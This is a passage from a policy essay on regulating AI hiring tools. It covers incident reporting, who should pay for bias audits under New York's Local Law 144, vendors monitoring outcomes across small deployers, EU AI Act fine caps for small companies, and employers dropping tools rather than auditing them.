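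Another risk is that lawyers will advise companies to report every small fault just in case, which would bury the serious reports among trivial ones. A short list of qualifying events would limit this. Victims should keep their right to compensation regardless. A regulator could use the pilot that GovAI suggests to compare the number and quality of reports before and after.

### Who pays for monitoring

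Local Law 144 makes employers pay for audits of their hiring tools, although most employers rent these tools from vendors. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. Without that access, an audit cannot examine the most likely sources of a problem.

They may also pay for the same work many times. Suppose 200 employers use one vendor's tool and each spends $20,000 on an audit, or $4 million in total. If the vendor instead spent $100,000 on a thorough test and each employer spent $2,000 to check its own results, the total would be $500,000. The vendor would probably pass its costs on to the employers, but they would still pay far less. Employers would need their own checks because the way they set up a tool can create a gap that the vendor's test doesn't show.

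Small deployers often have too few cases to monitor outcomes on their own, however much they spend. Suppose a shop receives ten applications a year from people over 50. At a shortlisting rate of 15 per cent, it would expect to shortlist 1.5 of them. With the ratio of 0.74 from the earlier example, it would expect to shortlist 1.1. The shop would need decades to notice the difference, but its vendor could notice it within weeks by combining results from hundreds of shops. The law should therefore require the vendor to monitor outcomes and its customers to supply the data.

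A small deployer can still, at little cost, keep its records, tell people how to complain, pass complaints to the vendor, and decide who may switch the tool off. The AI Act limits fines for most small companies to a percentage of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. For a breach with a limit of 3 per cent or €15 million, a shop with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. Separate rules cover fines for developers of general-purpose models, and they don't include this reduction for small companies.

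Some employers give up a tool rather than monitor it. In New York, a few stopped using automated hiring tools because of Local Law 144, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This is a good result if the tools were unfair, but the human recruiters who then make the decisions may be just as biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.
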